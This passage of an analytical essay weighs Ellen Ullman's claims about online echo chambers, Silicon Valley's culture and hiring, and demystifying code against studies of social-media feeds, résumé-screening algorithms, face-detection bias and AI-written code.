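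Ullman believed, with regret, that some of her warnings had come true, but she could also be more measured. She told Johnston that the internet was a tool and "not evil", and that a rise in digital subscriptions to *The New York Times* after the election showed how many people were hungry for the truth. Gallup's figures suggest these were mainly Democrats, whose trust in the media rose from 51 to 72 percent between 2016 and 2017, while Republicans' trust stayed at 14 percent. She also said the internet can carry truth into countries such as China, Russia and Turkey, but warned that it is a choke point that makes it easy for tyrants to shut parts of it down. Turkey had blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 and kept it blocked until January 2020.

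Her claim about thought bubbles is easier to test. She told Knowledge at Wharton that people who depend on their neighbors have to learn to tolerate them, while people online can stay among those who agree with them. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), measured how often conservatives and liberals encountered each other in different settings. They found that online news audiences were more politically separated than the audiences of most offline media, but much less so than groups of neighbors, co-workers or family. Their data come from before Facebook was a major source of news.

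Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro then asked whether polarization had grown most among the people who used the internet most. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), they combined eight measures from surveys that began before the web was common. Polarization had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who were far more likely to be online. This is strong evidence against the idea that internet use alone made people partisan. It can't rule out an indirect effect, because an older person who never goes online may still watch television news about a tweet. In a later comparison of twelve wealthy countries over four decades, the same researchers found that hostility between parties had grown most in the United States and fallen in six others, although the internet had spread through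 all of them.

Around the 2020 election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. On Facebook, they also saw about two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources, which the usual ranking had partly filtered out.

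Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested something close to the bubble Ullman described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). About half of what the median user saw came from like-minded sources, and 15 percent came from sources on the other side. In a study of some 23,000 people, the researchers cut the like-minded share by about a third for three months and found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

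These results suggest that feeds don't change attitudes quickly, but three months is a short time for people who had used Facebook for years. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking during the study to reduce misinformation, so the comparison was not with Facebook's normal feed.

Experiments on X (Twitter until 2023) have since found that feeds can affect political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms felt about two points warmer toward that party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the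 same amount. The researchers compared the two-point shift to about three years of change in these feelings nationwide.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on moved people toward conservative positions on some issues, including the criminal investigations of Trump, but did not make them more hostile to the other party. Switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed. The algorithm also pushed down posts from traditional news organizations. This finding is the closest to Ullman's account of people bypassing journalists, but here the company's algorithm bypassed them, not the users, and this was seven years after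 the 2016 election, under a new owner.

Ullman's forecast of how information would travel has therefore held up better than her forecast of how this would affect people. Politicians and activists do reach the public without going through editors, and newspapers have lost much of their power to decide what counts as news. The evidence that people chose to isolate themselves, and became extreme as a result, is much weaker.

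### Getting off the internet

Ullman's remedy was in-person political organizing. "Organizing has to be local", she told Lopatto, and she asked how many people knew their school board or who was running for local office. She thought Republicans had understood this and worked up from local government to the state legislatures while Democrats neglected the lower levels. Republicans gained about 680 state legislative seats in 2010, but a national committee had spent some $30 million on those races, so the victory did not come only from local organizing.

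On the WELL she told young women to study what the women's movement of the 1970s had won and how it had split over class and race. She wanted groups that could survive setbacks and contentious meetings. She wrote that software could help once such a group took control of it. But she had no patience with non-profits in WeWork offices that saw a problem from above and thought an app would solve it. She also wondered whether a writer sounding alarms was doing any more than people who argued on Facebook.

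People do seem to spend more time with family and friends when they leave Facebook. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), for which they recruited 2,743 users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left also became less polarized in their views on political issues, though they knew less about the news. But a larger study around the 2020 election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, found no significant change in polarization. People who left took less part in politics, mainly because they did less online, and the study found no sign that they made up for it offline.

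Ullman acknowledged that people could use the internet to organize locally, and one of the largest movements against Trump did so. In December 2016 a few former congressional staff members posted a Google document on how to pressure members of Congress. Thousands of local groups formed around the guide under the name Indivisible and met in living rooms and at their representatives' town halls.

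## Who did she think should write the code?

Ullman wanted outsiders to write more of Silicon Valley's software, and everyone else to learn enough programming to question it. She told Meis that venture capitalists, mostly rich white men, fund founders who are overwhelmingly male, young, and white or Asian. Those founders, she said, look for managers like themselves, and the managers look for programmers like themselves, until the company is "a closed society of young men". On Knowledge at Wharton, she added that people who create technology put their conscious and unconscious values into it.

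### Finding a good fit

Some of her examples were about age. Y Combinator, which gives start-ups their first funding, asked applicants how old they were. One founder told his human-resources person that he wanted a vice president under 26, was told this was illegal, and got one anyway. The New Republic recalled that Paul Graham, who ran Y Combinator, had said investors had a cutoff of 32 in mind. Favoring young founders seems a poor way to make money. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new American companies were 45 on average when they started them.

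The evidence on how investors treat women is mixed. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, in *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship* (2020), emailed 80,000 pitches for invented start-ups to 28,000 investors, choosing the sender's sex and race at random. Women's names drew about 8 percent more interested replies than men's. But a reply doesn't commit an investor to anything, and companies founded only by women received about 2 percent of American venture capital in both 2017 and 2024, according to PitchBook, which tracks private investment. Companies with at least one female founder received roughly a fifth in 2024. Fewer women than men seek this kind of funding, so the shares can't show how much of the gap comes from investors' choices.

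Ullman went to an event where would-be founders pitched to investors. Most of the ideas were delivery and valet services for wealthy people. Afterwards, she told Lopatto, a man described his software for scanning résumés to find candidates who were a good fit for a company. She objected that a good fit would mean more people like those already there. He said that might be true, but "I'm working for the company not society."

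Amazon had already tried something similar. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon gave up on it. The founder was also wrong to assume that a company has to choose between its own interests and society's. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested résumé-screening programs on a large firm's past applicants. A program that simply learned from earlier hires selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Another, which gave extra credit to the kinds of applicants the firm knew least about, chose a better and more diverse group than the firm's recruiters had.

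### Whose values end up in the code?

Ullman had been making a version of this argument since an essay she began in 1994, reprinted as Ullman (1996), *Out of time*. The essay describes an upside-down hierarchy in which programmers earned more money and respect the closer their code was to the hardware, and the least for programs that ordinary people used. She saw women everywhere at a conference for computer trainers and technical writers, fewer at a graphics meeting, and hardly any among chip designers.

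In the essay, Ullman also explains how contempt for users gets into a program. To build software that never crashes, a designer has to imagine the stupidest thing anyone might do and block it, and after months of this starts to see the user as an imbecile. Her example is a Macintosh that reports a defective disk and offers a single button, marked "OK". "The engineer's assumptions and presumptions are in the code," she concluded. This is a good account of how a working habit shapes a product, but any careful designer has to anticipate mistakes, whatever their sex or background.

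In 1994 Ullman blamed engineers, but by 2017 she mostly blamed the people who paid them. She told Meis that engineers were not "in charge" of where computing was going. In an October 2017 interview, reposted as *Ellen Ullman on Code, Conscience, and the Museum of Me* (Costa, 2022), she said that people at the top, not engineers, decide what gets written.

In Lebkowsky and Ullman, Ari Davidow complained that people had blamed programmers for the year-2000 bug when nobody had wanted to pay for the repairs. Ullman agreed that funding was "the ultimate driver". Davidow had come close to raising a problem with her remedy. If funders decide what gets built, a new set of programmers may build what the old set built. Ullman hoped that newcomers who understood the technology would shake up the values of the inner circle, but she expected to be old by the time it happened.

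Programmers have some power when they act together. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

Ullman did not think women would write kinder software. When a journalist asked her whether women programmers had more empathy, she answered "Hell, no!", she recalled in Ullman and Evans. She feared the idea would trap women in a "pink ghetto" of front-end work, which deals with the part of a program that users see. Women at Google had complained that this work was not a technical track. Any benefit from a wider mix of programmers therefore has to come from what their experience leads them to notice. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist at MIT, found that face-detection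 software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three companies' products in *Gender Shades* (2018). The products misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time, and that of lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time.

A larger experiment only partly supports Ullman. For *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 engineers write programs to predict people's mathematical ability. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data, and programs by women and minority engineers were no less biased than anyone else's. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, so combining the work of different groups gave better predictions. The results favor mixed teams, but also suggest that a mixed team with biased data will still produce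 a biased system.

### Uber, the Google memo and a canceled panel

Asked whether the culture had changed since her early essays, Ullman told Lopatto that it was "actually worse in the start-up world". She called it a gladiator culture, and said that Uber had the same culture she had lived in, but with far more reach. Colleagues had called her stupid and a dumb female. She told Knowledge at Wharton that the men were rough on one another too, but that with her there was an almost vicious edge.

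It is hard to measure whether manners have got worse, but women held a smaller share of American computing jobs in 2023 than in 1991. Their share was about 36 percent in 1991, 26 percent in 2017 and 27 percent in 2023, according to federal labor statistics. Women made up about a fifth of software developers in both 2017 and 2023.

She also disliked what Uber was doing to taxi drivers. She told Johnston that immigrants had put their children through school by driving cabs, and that "disruption" removed these drivers from the middle of the economy and sent the winnings to founders and investors. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey, in *Drivers of disruption?* (2018), found that the hourly earnings of employed taxi drivers fell by about 10 percent in American cities after Uber arrived, but the number of taxi drivers did not fall.

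Ullman was better at criticizing the culture around the Google memo than at describing what the memo said. Euronews' *Google memo* (2017) said James Damore's document criticized the company's measures to promote gender and racial diversity. In Leah's *Female tech pioneer* (2017), which seems to draw on the same conversation that Salon printed the following May, Ullman said he had complained that women couldn't be good engineers because they couldn't sleep under their desks all night. The memo doesn't mention sleeping under desks. In *The Google Manifesto*, Damore wrote about average differences between populations, including a stronger wish among women for work-life balance, and suggested making part-time work more acceptable.

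Ullman called working all night "bad engineering", because people solve hard problems by backing away from them. She told Salon that the shower was a great place to find bugs.

Ullman also told Knowledge at Wharton that South by Southwest in Austin had dropped a 2015 panel on women in gaming after death threats and put it online instead. Jon Lebkowsky, who was hosting the WELL discussion, corrected her account. There had been threats, and the festival had canceled two panels planned for March 2016. According to PBS's *SXSW courts Gamergate controversy*, one was about using web design to prevent harassment, and the other included people accused of taking part in the harassment of women in gaming. BuzzFeed and Vox Media announced they were pulling out, and after wide criticism the festival reversed its decision and added a full day on online harassment. Engadget's *SXSW removes Gamergate panel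 from online harassment day* (2015) reported that the first panel would be part of that day and the second would move elsewhere.

### A second boom

Ullman told The New Republic that the first internet boom was "kind of punky", while the people in the second were more like a well-drilled army. She worried that both would end the same way for small investors. In the first, the public bought shares late and lost their money when the market crashed. In the second, start-ups stayed private for longer, so ordinary people could only watch the valuations climb. She told Lopatto that when a company finally went public, people would rush in just as insiders were deciding the company wasn't so good after all. She gave Snap and Twitter as examples. She told Salon that Uber had lost $645 million in one quarter and that this was an improvement. She had no sympathy for venture capitalists, who expected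 most of their companies to fail.

Uber turned out to be a poor example. It sold shares to the public at $45 in May 2019, and they fell on the first day. But it made its first annual operating profit in 2023, and shareholders who kept their shares came out ahead. WeWork, the office-rental company she called "the devil", fits her fear much better. Private investors valued it at $47 billion in early 2019. It reached the stock market in 2021 at about $9 billion and filed for bankruptcy two years later, and its shareholders lost everything. The wider market did not repeat the first crash. The Nasdaq index fell by about a third in 2022, compared with more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002.

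### Three or four people and an online course

Ullman's remedy was for the general public to learn some programming, which she usually described as demystifying code. She did not expect most people to become programmers, or even to like programming. She suggested to Lopatto that three or four people take an online course together, so they could spot the instructor's prejudices and filter them out by talking among themselves. She had audited such courses, and told Costa that one assumption she found in them was that students wanted to earn a billion dollars. Anyone who discovered a passion for programming would then start their first computer-science class with some knowledge and a reason to stay.

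She did not want coding to be a core part of education. "I don't believe knowledge of computing joins the canon", she told Knowledge at Wharton. She thought a society needs to learn the humanities, history and science, with programming as an adjunct to them. This is in tension with her statement to Johnston that everyone should have some exposure to programming, since only schools reach nearly everyone. She also told Costa that ideally schools would teach it. An optional course would satisfy both wishes in theory, but the students who chose it would probably be those who already felt welcome.

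She wanted the change to start with ordinary people. Her favorite example, which she described to Costa, was an app that undocumented day laborers had asked a group of coders to build. Workers could enter the license plate of an employer who hadn't paid, to warn others not to get into the van. The app was probably Jornaler@, which a workers' center in Queens helped to develop.

Corporate programs, by contrast, would provoke a fierce backlash, she told Salon. At a Python programming conference that had tried to welcome women, people had covered a comment wall with pornographic notes. But top-down efforts can work. At PyCon, the largest Python conference, women gave about 1 percent of the talks in 2011 and 40 percent in 2016, after organizers set out to recruit them. Harvey Mudd College in California raised women's share of its computer-science majors from about 10 to 40 percent within several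 years, partly by teaching beginners separately from students who could already program.

Grassroots groups may also need corporate money. Ullman went to meetups run by Women Who Code and said on the WELL that such organizations did bring about change (Lebkowsky and Ullman). Women Who Code closed in April 2024, citing a loss of funding.

She raised the problem of geography herself. She found thousands of meetups in the Bay Area, one in the Bronx, and none in Buffalo or Utica. Online courses reach those places, though she admitted that a student still needs a computer.

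*Life in Code* advises women to get what they need from a prejudiced teacher and use their anger as motivation. Johnston asked whether this was the only way into programming. "I don't mean put up with it. I mean use it," Ullman replied. She argued that if every woman who met sexism left, no woman would be there to change things, and that writing blogs about it would not be enough.

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer who had left Uber, published a blog post describing how the company had handled her reports of sexual harassment. Uber then commissioned an investigation, fired more than twenty people, and lost its chief executive by June. Fowler could write the post only because she had worked there, which partly supports Ullman, but it had its effect after she left. Ullman herself wrote in the 1990s essay that she gave up full-time engineering for consulting because she found the culture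 "very teen-age boy puerile". Her advice is sensible for someone who has decided to stay, but it puts most of the burden on the people with the least power to change the company.

According to Kirkus Reviews, Ullman also worried in the book that programmers might no longer earn a living wage if everyone could code. This has not happened so far. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in 2017 after inflation, even though colleges were awarding many more computing degrees.

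### When the code is not worth reading

Ullman herself raised the most serious objection to her position. If even the programmers who write machine-learning software can't follow how it reaches its results, a citizen who has taken an online course has little chance of finding out by reading the code.

Outsiders can still test what such a system does. Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs of 1,270 people through each product and counted the errors, without needing the companies' code. For this kind of work, some knowledge of statistics and a right of access are more useful than a beginner's programming course.

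Access to algorithms is hard to get. Ullman told Costa that she had hopes for a Bronx councilman's bill that would make New York City examine its own algorithms for bias. The council set up a task force instead, and some of its members later complained that the city would not tell them which systems it used. A later city law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18, although the law lets employers decide whether it covers their software.

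Ullman also told Knowledge at Wharton that programming was "becoming routinized for the easiest tasks", such as making web pages. The trend later went much further. In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic said its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's September code contributions, a figure LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025, Claude's share of production code had been in the low single digits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026).

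An increase in code does not mean an equal increase in finished work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported that Anthropic's typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while research staff estimated that their own output had risen about fourfold. It also reported that one engineer had not written a line of code in five months.

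Models that write code change her remedy in ways she did not anticipate. Three friends in Utica can now describe an app in plain English and have a model build it, without a meetup or a venture capitalist. The day laborers might not need to find sympathetic coders. But people who make software this way can finish without understanding any of it, and they now also have to question the values of the few companies that train the models.

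Entry-level programming jobs are also becoming scarcer. Ullman told Knowledge at Wharton that easy tools gave retrained workers a way into the industry. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to show that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while older developers' employment held up.
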